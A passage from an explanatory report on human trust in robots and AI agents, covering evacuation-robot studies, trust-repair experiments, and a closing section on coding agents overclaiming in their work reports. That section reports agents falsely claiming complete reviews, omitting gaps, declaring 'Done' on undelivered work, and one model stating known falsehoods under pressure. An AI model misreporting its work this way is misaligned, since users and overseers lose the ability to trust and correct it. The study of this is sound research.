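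It is also unclear which of the robot's features reassured people, because the smoke trials did not vary its label, lights and confident pointing separately. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same research programme, describes the effects of a robot's human likeness and of people's existing attitudes to automation as still a matter of speculation.

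Salem and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in a calmer setting. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), 40 people met a home robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. People who had met the faulty version rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did as it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

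Participants in both studies may have been trusting the researchers more than the robot. Someone who pours juice on a plant in a university's test house can assume that the university has considered what the juice will do to the plant. People also trust robots in this way outside experiments. A hotel guest who sees a guide robot will probably assume that the hotel tested it, and that assumption is an implicit assurance whether or not it is correct.

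### Eyes, attention and expression

A machine's appearance can affect what people expect of it before it has done anything. Hietanen and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland showed people pairs of computer-generated humanoid robots that were identical except that one had eyes. As Piacente (2026) reports in *Los ojos aumentan la conexión con los robots humanoides*, people thought the robots with eyes were more capable of thinking, feeling and acting intentionally. The study measured beliefs about pictures, so it can't show whether people would rely more on a real robot with eyes. Appearance can also mislead people about physical safety. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a soft-looking robot can still injure someone if it is heavy or moving fast enough.

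A robot's manner can affect how much people rely on it as well as what they think of it. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), Manor, Cohen and colleagues varied a robotic dog's attentiveness and competence separately. Eighty students each took turns with the dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The competent dog found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found one useful cube and otherwise only useless cubes or none. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The inattentive dog stayed away and did not react. Each student worked with one of the four combinations.

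The students then solved nine visual puzzles. Before the student answered each one, the dog stood beside the answer it recommended. The researchers told everyone that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, and it gave wrong answers to five of the harder puzzles. Manor and colleagues counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Those whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive did so less often. This difference in copying was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but the same pattern was much clearer in a questionnaire about the dog's reliability and ability. In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities. One said that "it made me feel that I could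 count on it". Another took its attentiveness as evidence that it was sophisticated, although a hidden researcher was controlling it.

On the questionnaire, attentiveness affected trust more than competence did. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for competence (partial eta squared, calculated from the published statistics). This doesn't show that people generally care more about attention than ability, because the attentiveness conditions differed more. They differed by 3.4 points on a nine-point scale in how warm students thought the dog was, while the competence conditions differed by only 1.5 points in how competent they thought it was. A larger difference in competence, such as a dog that never found anything, might have had a larger effect on trust.

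Even the students who trusted the competent dog had little reason to copy its puzzle answers, because skill at finding cubes is almost no evidence of skill at abstract reasoning. The experiment also measured only how often people followed wrong advice. If the attentive dog made students equally willing to follow right answers, it changed how much they relied on it but not how well they could tell good advice from bad.

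*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about charm. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment in detail. Fifty men interacted with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the rest it said the same things without moving. Each man chatted with the robot, then chose a survival item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for different choices, and the researchers recorded whether he changed his mind.

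The robot behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. The men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually linked to bonding, rose as the robot made mistakes. With the expressive robot, higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, and lower trust was associated with less influence.

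Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make a robot's mistakes disproportionately damaging to trust. The evidence is indirect. It rests mainly on links between brain activity, hormones, trust and influence that appeared only with the expressive robot, and Krueger calls these links exploratory. The errors also always came at the end of a session of about two and a half hours, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop in trust. Further analyses with the order varied gave only small support for the pattern. The researchers also say in DT Next's *New brain study* that they tested only young men and one robot model.

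The two experiments may have had different results because their robots failed in different ways. The dog stayed pleasant while failing to find cubes, but Pepper's mistakes were rude or unreasonable, so its friendly manner could hardly make up for them. Pepper also gave reasons that people could recognize as bad, while the students had no feedback on the puzzles and may not have known when the dog was wrong. If so, a friendly manner protects a machine's reputation best when its mistakes are hard to see, which is also when users most need to be suspicious.

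### Quick answers

In *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* (2023), the psychologists Colombatto and Fleming found that people infer confidence from quick answers. This often works with other people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. But a computer's response time may depend on how busy a server is or how long the answer is, which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

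Speed can even mislead users. A robot that skips the slow simulations behind a confidence forecast will answer sooner, and may therefore seem more confident than one that has run them. Designers who want users to value the simulations have to explain what the delay is for.

### Is a human-like manner a fair way to win trust?

Manor and colleagues think designers should use attentiveness. They imagine a warehouse robotic arm that leans and looks towards the worker beside it and makes cheerful gestures at the right moments, so that the worker keeps trusting it despite occasional errors. They consider this especially valuable for machines that learn from people, because users may abandon such a machine before it has had time to improve.

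Wagner recounts that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. He suggests that a guide robot may need a commanding presence to get people to leave. If the robot can lead people to a safe exit but looks like a toy, they could die because they trust it too little and hesitate.

The main argument against a human-like manner is that good and bad machines can share it. The dog's happy dance was equally convincing whether or not the dog could find cubes, so trust based on the dance is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Trust of this kind also led students to adopt wrong answers in the puzzle task. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) treats it as an ethical challenge to design robots that people perceive as safe and that can win their trust, but a robot can seem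 safe and win trust without being safe.

There is also a practical objection. De Visser, one of the researchers in the Pepper experiment, told Drexel University that being expressive makes an unreliable robot "a more disappointing one" because it raises people's expectations. The objection would matter less to a company that doesn't depend on repeat customers.

The objections seem decisive when designers use a friendly manner to make up for a robot's mistakes. Manor and colleagues present this compensating effect as a benefit, but it is a disadvantage to the user whenever the robot is wrong. Their warehouse worker may well be better off continuing to use an arm that sometimes fails, but the arm's record is a better reason to do so than its cheerful gestures, and the worker still has to watch for errors that the gestures don't reveal.

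A human-like manner is much easier to justify when it conveys something true. A glance can show where a robot's camera is pointing, a nod can confirm that it has registered a command, and legible motion can show which object it is about to pick up. The guide robot's commanding tone is acceptable for the same reason if the robot uses it only when it has good evidence that its route is safe. Otherwise, the tone will most strongly persuade frightened people, who are the least likely to question it.

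### What can designers do about cues they did not intend?

Designers can start by finding out which cues people respond to. The robotic dog experiment is a useful model because it varied manner and ability separately. Such a test also needs a group that works without the machine, because people can make the same mistakes on their own. Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to check that people's expectations match what a robot has been shown to do, and to include passers-by and people with little experience of robots. This is especially important for appearance, because passers-by have little else to judge a robot by.

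Silence needs different treatment, because it is informative only if the designer makes it so. After the *Royal Majesty* accident, the NTSB recommended that GPS receivers clearly indicate when they are using dead reckoning and sound a continuous alarm until someone turns it off. It also recommended that bridge systems compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when accuracy changes. The comparison is the most important measure, because it would have exposed the error even if nobody had anticipated a loose cable. A line of text on the map, such as "last satellite position: 30 hours ago", would also have helped, since the ship's symbol looked the same with or without a satellite signal.

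Adding alarms can also cause problems. Before the company moved the antenna, the ship's GPS signal had often dropped out for a few minutes at a time. If a loud alarm had sounded each time, the officers would have learned to silence it without looking, and they might have done the same on the day the cable came loose.

The autopilot's manufacturer warned in its manual that navigators might lose interest in supervising a system that works faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision next. The NTSB insisted that a person must remain primarily responsible for navigation. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a machine can compare two receivers every second and leave the officer to decide what to do when they disagree.

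Reassuring features should also disappear when the machine has a fault. Robinette and his co-authors argue that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (paper quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, 2016). A guide robot that has lost track of its position could turn off its lights and lower its arms. An earlier warning may not be enough. An experimenter had told some participants in the staged fire that the robot was broken, and most of them apparently still followed it once it lit up and began to point.

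*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites people's willingness to follow a malfunctioning robot as one reason to design robots that merely keep out of the way during an evacuation. This removes the risk of bad guidance, but it also gives up the chance to help people who are lost or still sitting at their desks. Keeping out of the way is probably the better choice for a delivery or cleaning robot, because its uniform colours or flashing lights could make people follow it even though nobody designed it to lead them out.

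## Can a machine win back trust after failing?

A machine can win back some trust after a failure, but what it says has little effect on average. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, comparing robots that tried to repair trust with robots that didn't. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful", Esterwood told Hindi (2025) in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Some experiments have found much larger effects. The results depend on how people interpret the failure, when the robot speaks and how often it has failed before.

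### What a robot can say

Most experiments test four strategies. In *Do You Still Trust Me?*, Esterwood and Robert report preliminary results for 164 people who checked boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. They had the robot pick some wrong boxes and then make one of the statements below, according to the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*. The last column follows the theory in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) and later work by the same group.

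| Strategy | What the robot said | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The user forgives the robot |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The user blames something else |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The user understands the failure |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The user expects better results in future |

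Many apologies have several components. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible ones: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. This makes studies hard to compare, because one may treat a promise as part of an apology while another treats it separately.

An apology also seems to require someone who can be sorry. Esterwood and Robert (2023) argue in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that people will find a robot's regret insincere if they don't believe it can feel, and its promises empty if they don't believe it has intentions. In their experiment with 400 people, beliefs about the robot's mind mattered for apologies and denials.

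### Lack of ability or lack of integrity?

A failure can suggest that someone lacks ability or integrity, and people weigh the two kinds of evidence differently. A mathematician who solves a hard problem still seems brilliant after a slip in addition, while a student who cheats once may be remembered as a cheat. Admitting a lack of ability should therefore damage trust less than admitting dishonesty. In 2004, Kim and colleagues tested this by having people play hiring managers and watch interviews with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the alleged cause was ignorance of the tax code, but the reverse was true when the accountant was accused of doing it on purpose.

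*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) repeated the comparison with a robot. Each of 82 people played a ten-round shooting game on a tablet against a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilize the player's spaceship, but then used it. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, suggesting a lack of ability, and with others it celebrated, suggesting a lack of integrity. After the round, it either apologized or denied having pressed the button.

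In the next round, the players had their own chance to immobilize the robot. Doing so earned about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other power-up, so it was mainly a way to retaliate. The table shows how many did it:

| What the robot did when it broke the promise | Then apologized | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Celebrated | 30% | 60% |

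The differences faded in later rounds. In a questionnaire after the game, players who had heard about the wrong button trusted the robot more if it had apologized (3.54 out of 7) than if it had denied everything (2.73). This matches the result for the accountant. For the robot that had celebrated, denial scored slightly better than apology, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had no group in which the robot said nothing after the round, so it can't show whether the apologies repaired trust or the denials damaged it further.

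In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic failure of integrity than a robot breaking a promise in a game. A partner led participants through a simulated military mission and into a hazard. It then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second restored only their belief in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human. The weaker recovery after the second explanation seems right, since people have good reason to stay wary of a robot that put speed ahead of their safety.

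After failures of ability, accepting blame generally works better than shifting it. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites evidence that apologies restore more trust when speakers blame themselves rather than circumstances. Studies agree less about failures of integrity. Kox and colleagues note that some favour denial after these failures and apology after failures of ability, while others report the opposite. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. Denial is also risky for a machine that keeps records of what it does, because those records could expose a lie. Kim and colleagues found that when a person's denial turned out to be a lie, people trusted them less than if they had apologized.

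### When should a robot apologize?

Before their staged fire, Robinette and colleagues tested timing in a simulated office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, although a marked one was about as close. Of the participants it had led directly, 71% followed its directions, compared with 24% of those it had led on a detour.

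Other participants also took the detour, but the robot then displayed a speech bubble meant to repair their trust. The message "I promise to be a better guide next time", displayed on reaching the meeting room, had no significant effect. But when the robot displayed "I promise to be a better guide this time" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake. Apologies showed a similar pattern, but the difference between early and late apologies was not significant (p = 0.089), so the evidence on timing is stronger for promises.

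Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may not be a next time. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because only one survey question and a short description of the emergency separated the two moments. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. Judging by the group sizes, this removed about two in five of the people who saw a speech bubble and left only 25 in the early-promise group. The results therefore describe people who noticed the message, and many people in a real fire would not notice it.

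*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), however, cites a review in which apologies worked better soon after a failure and lost their effect with time. This finding and the office simulation's could both be true, since even the simulation's late messages came soon after the detour. A robot could also apologize immediately and mention the failure again before the next decision.

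### Does anything still work after the third failure?

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, studied a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes and responded to each one with the same trust-repair strategy. By the third mistake, none of the four strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in the eyes of the 240 participants. Denials did worst throughout, while apologies, explanations and promises restored participants' belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

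Robert says in the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) that the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". That overstates the evidence, because a strategy that doesn't fully restore trust can still be better than silence. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

People would also have been wrong to trust such a robot as much as they did before it failed. In Esterwood and Robert's similar experiment with 400 people, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. Its record was perfect before the first mistake, but after each mistake it had been right only two-thirds of the time. Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before they try to repair trust, which would also make the repair more honest.

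Promises to do better should be an especially fragile way to repair trust, because the next mistake breaks them. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. But in *Three Strikes*, promises worked about as well as apologies and explanations, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

A machine may win back trust more effectively by doing something for the user than by making any statement. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust. Compensation was the most effective repair. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort.

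### A sad face and an apology

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested whether expressions help. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologized aloud and asked for a second chance. Average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 changed as follows:

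| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The apology improved people's impression of the robot's warmth more than of its competence. In the fetching task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, but competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The repeated apologies in *Three Strikes* similarly restored belief in the robot's good intentions but not in its ability.

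The experiment can't show how much of the recovery the apology caused, because the robot apologized to everyone. Ratings might have recovered anyway, and people may rate a robot more kindly when a questionnaire comes straight after an apology. The share of participants willing to give the robot another task was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. Some of those still willing said the apology had justified one more try.

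Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, average trust fell further after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would prefer immediate action. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their preference fits the result on compensation.

### Explaining a surprise as it happens

Some losses of trust are avoidable because the machine has only done something unexpected, not failed. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, had 82 people follow a robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies. In training, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the mission itself, it left the route before the river was in sight. It said nothing to half of the participants and told the others, "A faster alternative route has been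 detected, because the river had dried up."

Trust dropped in the silent robot but stayed stable in the one that explained itself. Immediately after the turn, the difference was 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The explanations did not make the mission feel more demanding or reduce people's performance on a second task.

Half of each group then learned that the shortcut had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half learned that the riverbed was quicksand and the mission had failed. Final trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and an earlier explanation did not reduce the effect of failure. Participants trusted a robot that had explained itself and failed about as much as one that had stayed silent and succeeded.

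The robot that explained itself also spoke throughout the mission, so its voice might account for some of the difference. Kox and colleagues reply that its routine messages had no effect during training, when everything went to plan. That is reasonable evidence, although a voice could matter more when something unexpected happens. Testing a robot that announced the turn without giving a reason would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the voice.

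A more serious limitation for studying appropriate reliance is that participants heard the same explanation whether or not the riverbed was safe to cross. The explanation therefore protected trust in a robot about to fail as well as in one about to succeed. Participants also had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it. The experiment shows that an explanation can prevent a loss of trust, but not that it helps people decide when to overrule a robot.

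Even so, an explanation before the event has a practical advantage over an apology afterwards, because the user can still act on it. A supervisor who hears that the river has dried up can ask what evidence the robot has, or order it back to the bridge. Kox and colleagues recommend that robots ask permission before departing from a plan, or that people agree in advance when a robot may do so without asking. After a failure, a message can affect only the next decision. The late promise in the office simulation may have worked because it was also an assurance about the task ahead. Advance explanations can't cover failures that the robot doesn't predict, so users will still need an account of those afterwards.

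### Restoring trust when nothing has changed

A promise to improve can restore trust in a machine that hasn't improved. In the office simulation, the robot displayed such a promise, but the researchers hadn't made it any better at finding exits. The message "This exit is closer" also restored trust, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants didn't check. In the shooting game, the most successful repair was the robot's claim that it had pushed the wrong button, but the researchers had programmed it to make that choice. Sebo and colleagues warn that such excuses may mislead people about what a robot can do and what it is for.

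More specific statements are easier to check. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which delivery robots make mistakes. In one version, the robot says only that it is sorry and will make sure the mistake doesn't happen again. In another, it says that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, which anyone can check by looking at the lens. But the researchers scripted both statements, and a company could just as easily script the second without cleaning anything.

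Restoring trust in a machine that hasn't changed is sometimes justified. Suppose a robot gets 95% of deliveries right and its user gets 85% right by hand. After one bad delivery, the user wrongly guesses that the robot's rate is only 70% and stops using it. A message that persuaded the user to return to the robot would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. But if the robot's true rate were 70%, the same message would lower the success rate by 15 points. "This was my first error in 20 deliveries" would be a better message than a promise, because only a robot with a good record could truthfully send it.

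Researchers could apply the test for warranted trust here, by fixing the fault in half of the robots before the attempt at repair and checking whether trust rises more in those. None of these experiments made that comparison, so they show how to raise trust after a failure but not how to raise it only when the machine deserves it. (Whether a machine's promise binds anyone is a separate question.)

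### Stored goodwill or just enough trust?

In 2020, de Visser and colleagues suggested that people and robots build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks over many interactions and affects how well the relationship survives a failure. On this view, a relationship with a robot that has been helpful for months can survive a mistake that would end a new one. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots lost only a modest amount of trust after a failure. This loosely fits the idea, although they arrived with their goodwill rather than building it up with this robot.

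Goodwill can also keep people from noticing a machine's decline. The GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had worked well for so long that the ship's officers may have been slower to suspect it. A robot can also earn goodwill by being charming, as the attentive robotic dog did, and not only by being reliable. De Visser and colleagues recognize the danger of too much trust, and Webb and Hunt credit them with methods for "dampening" it, such as warning people when a task may be beyond the robot. Emergency teams also often work with robots they have never used before, and have no time to build up goodwill.

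Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means aiming for enough trust to carry out the mission instead of repairing trust completely. The amount needed depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust to work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs more than it warrants. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it or give a person more control so that less is required.

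To do this during a mission, each robot would estimate how much its teammates trust it from signs such as manual overrides, close monitoring and how far away people stand. Webb and Hunt also suggest measuring how closely people's movements match the robot's, which was correlated with changes in trust in their experiment with 22 participants. After losing contact with the robots, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

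These signs are ambiguous. A supervisor may override a robot because they distrust it, or because they have seen a hole in the floor. A robot that interpreted the override as a lack of trust might try to reassure the supervisor when it should be checking its route. Handing control to a person helps only if that person has the time and skill to take it. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested the whole framework on a mission.

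The bigger objection is that the mission may require more trust than the robot's ability justifies. Suppose a supervisor will let a robot search a building alone only if they believe it has at least a 70% chance of success, but its true chance is 50%. An apology or a promise that raised the supervisor's estimate to 70% would get the mission started by misleading them. Trust satisficing therefore needs an upper limit set by the robot's actual ability, as well as a lower limit set by the mission. When the lower limit is above the upper one, the team should give a person more control or choose a different robot.

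## Can people believe what AI agents report about their own work?

AI agents often report more than they have done, and the people who read these reports can't easily tell. A user can see a robot pick up the wrong box, but a coding agent may work out of sight for an hour and then write "Done, all tests pass". The user has to decide from that message whether to check the work, build on it or release it. The closing report is therefore an assurance, and often the only one the user reads. An overclaim is a report that describes more work, checking or success than there was.

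### Comparing reports with logs

The software that runs an agent can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs, so researchers can compare the agent's report with what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for twelve models in 1,140 runs. Each agent had to review a set of files and state the scope of its review. The five tasks were planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and examining three code repositories for security, infrastructure and release problems. Each set of files fit in the model's working context, and the researchers didn't sabotage any tools, so an agent could have read everything.

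The comparison had three steps:

1. For each file, the researchers identified the lines that appeared in no other file.
2. They searched the log for those lines. If even one had reached the agent, they counted the file as touched. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent that the first one puts to work on part of the task, also counted.
3. If any file remained untouched, another AI model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.

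This standard is lenient, since reading one line of a thousand-line file counts as touching it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In their reports, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

A user who sees only the agent's report needs to know how likely a claim of completeness is to be true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if the agents explicitly claimed completeness in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would be true.

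The models differed in how they misled users as well as in how often. The last three columns of the table cover incomplete reviews only:

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
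| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims, but its reports usually didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Gemini's figures come from only 40 runs because it refused the three code reviews. The other four models, whose weights anyone can download, misled users in 65% to 85% of their incomplete reviews. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete.

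The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

These percentages don't describe ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse. The experiment does establish that agents can make plainly false statements about their own actions when the task is feasible and nobody has pushed them to lie.

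### Real work, unsupported conclusions

Many overclaims in everyday work are subtler, because the agent has done most of what it describes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examines such claims in conversations between developers and agents. Its sample is drawn from 1,221 inaccurate self-reports identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026), and includes only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported.

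Yang and colleagues could classify 339 of the false or unsupported claims that users had caught agents making, and 235 of these (69.3%) overstated success. The others misreported an observation (such as the number of files created), credited evidence to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Because the sample includes only claims that users caught, the percentage doesn't measure how often agents overclaim.

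In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. The proposal came from a contributor's own copy of the project, called a fork. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the fork, so the pull request did not change.

The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under a different name, which changed nothing. It then found the mistake, sent the work to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained it. The merge, the tests and the first upload had all been real, but none of them showed that the work had reached its destination. A user who had asked for proof that the tests passed would have received it and still been misled about whether the work had arrived.

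Yang and colleagues also drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained. In 162 of them (37%), they found at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. This is the closest figure here to an everyday rate, but it covers only developers who chose to make their sessions public. It also treats a miscounted file the same as a fix that doesn't work.

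When users challenged a false claim, correcting it took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. One in ten cases took more than half an hour. If another agent takes over the work, it may also use the false report as its starting point, and nobody may go back to check what the first agent did.

### What the complaints count

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer visibly corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 of these "misalignment episodes", of which 22.58% (about 3,640) involved an inaccurate self-report. Even if those 3,640 had each occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would have contained one.

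This is well below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found by checking reports directly. The samples and methods differ, but part of the gap is probably false claims that developers never noticed. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds that had a visible resolution.

Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of episodes, while episodes overall have become rarer. The evidence for this growth is weak, because the increase was not statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools when the researchers analysed the two separately. Inaccurate self-reports account for more of the episodes in command-line tools (27%, compared with 20% in editors), so some of the apparent growth may have come from developers switching from editors to command-line tools.

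Complaints on Reddit provide a third kind of figure. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI classifier to search 163,487 posts about AI agents. It found 6,623 descriptions of failures. Of these, 679 (10.3%) were about agents that misreported their own actions. One user learned that an agent had not changed one of 15 files it had reported changing.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users about the same kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many respondents had experienced it (ρ = 0.03). The 10.3% therefore reflects what people post about and is a poor guide to what they experience.

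The four studies' main figures answer different questions:

| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 52.8% | 774 incomplete reviews, in five demanding tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.3% | 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | 435 sampled work reports |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
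| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |

The probability that an agent will overclaim on its next task depends on the task, the model and how much of the work is tedious to finish, so none of these figures gives that probability.

In the survey, users rated failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice. Misreported actions were among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Users tended to propose checking the agent's work by hand to deal with misrepresentation, which is reasonable but uses up some of the time they hoped to save by delegating.

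### What developers' own tests show

AI companies can examine training records and internal use that outsiders never see, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a measure of "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. An AI investigator tests the model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and an AI judge scores its behaviour. On this and related measures of honesty, Opus 5 misled users about as often as, or less often than, three other recent Claude models. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. Users can't work out from them how many completion claims to disbelieve.

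According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, when Fable 5 left a review incomplete, its report was misleading 75% of the time.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. In a test of this kind, the model summarizes a coding session that contains failures a user might miss, such as tests that didn't pass. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, so the model only has to mention it. To report that it never opened a file, the model has to compare what it did with what the user requested, because skipping a file leaves no trace in the record. A model could become much better at disclosing visible failures and still overlook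 or conceal work it never started.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same system card, describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 likewise lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false.

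A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Anthropic tried to guard against this by having Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest overall but identified two main shortfalls. The draft didn't mention signs that Opus 5 passes on subagents' claims without verifying them, and it understated measurements of how often the model makes confident claims and later retracts them. Anthropic revised the card in response. The check is useful but hardly independent, because one Claude model was reviewing an assessment of another.

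### Why do agents overclaim?

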